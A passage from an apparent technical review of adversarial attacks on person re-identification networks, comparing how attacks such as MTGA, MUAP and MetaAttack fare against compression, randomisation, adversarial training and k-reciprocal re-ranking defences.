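| MUAP | 42.9 | 57.4 | 48.5 | 53.6 |
| MTGA | 24.3 | 31.8 | 26.3 | 40.3 |

MTGA's drop rate is 72% without a defence, 62% with JPEG compression, 69% with randomisation and 42% on the adversarially trained network. Bian and colleagues report an mDR of 59.0% across the three defences, based on an average clean mAP of 80.0, but the three clean scores average 79.3, which makes the mDR 58.7%.

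Image processing can greatly change how two attacks compare. Without a defence, MetaAttack is almost as strong as MTGA on this network. Compressing the pictures first more than doubles the mAP that remains after MetaAttack, leaving MTGA far stronger. Randomisation raises MetaAttack's remaining mAP even further.

MUAP lost more of its effect under compression than the mis-ranking attack did. This is surprising because MUAP's smooth noise contains little fine detail and so should survive compression well. Bian and colleagues do not explain the result. Randomisation gave no protection against the mis-ranking attack, and mAP under that attack was slightly lower with the defence than without it.

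Adversarial training protects best against MTGA, but it lowers mAP by about 16 points on clean queries while raising it by 16 on perturbed ones. If an attacker perturbs a random share of the queries, adversarial training raises overall mAP only when that share exceeds about half. In a system that receives few perturbed queries, the defence lowers mAP overall, though the operator may care most about those few queries.

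All these attacks were trained without the defences. An attacker who expects compression could include it when training the generator. Random resizing during training similarly made universal landmark noise far more effective across different picture sizes. The table therefore measures how well existing noise survives processing, and a defence may do worse against an attacker who has prepared for it.

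### Re-ranking

Zhong and colleagues' re-ranking method ranks pictures higher when they share k-reciprocal neighbours with the query. Two pictures are k-reciprocal neighbours if each is among the other's k nearest. The method encodes each picture's set of these neighbours as a vector and compares the vectors.

Zhong and colleagues note that the benefit of re-ranking depends heavily on the quality of the initial ranking. This suggests that re-ranking could either reduce or increase the drop caused by an attack. If the noise is weak and one match remains near the top, re-ranking can use the neighbours that match shares with the person's other pictures to move them up the list. If strangers fill the top places, it may move up more pictures of those strangers instead.

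Zhong and colleagues tested only clean queries. Gong and colleagues used re-ranking in one of their defence tests, and the attack still removed most of the mAP. Measuring the effect of re-ranking itself would require running the same perturbed queries with and without it, at several noise limits. The tests should also vary the gallery size, because each added image of a different person can push a true match out of the list of k nearest neighbours.
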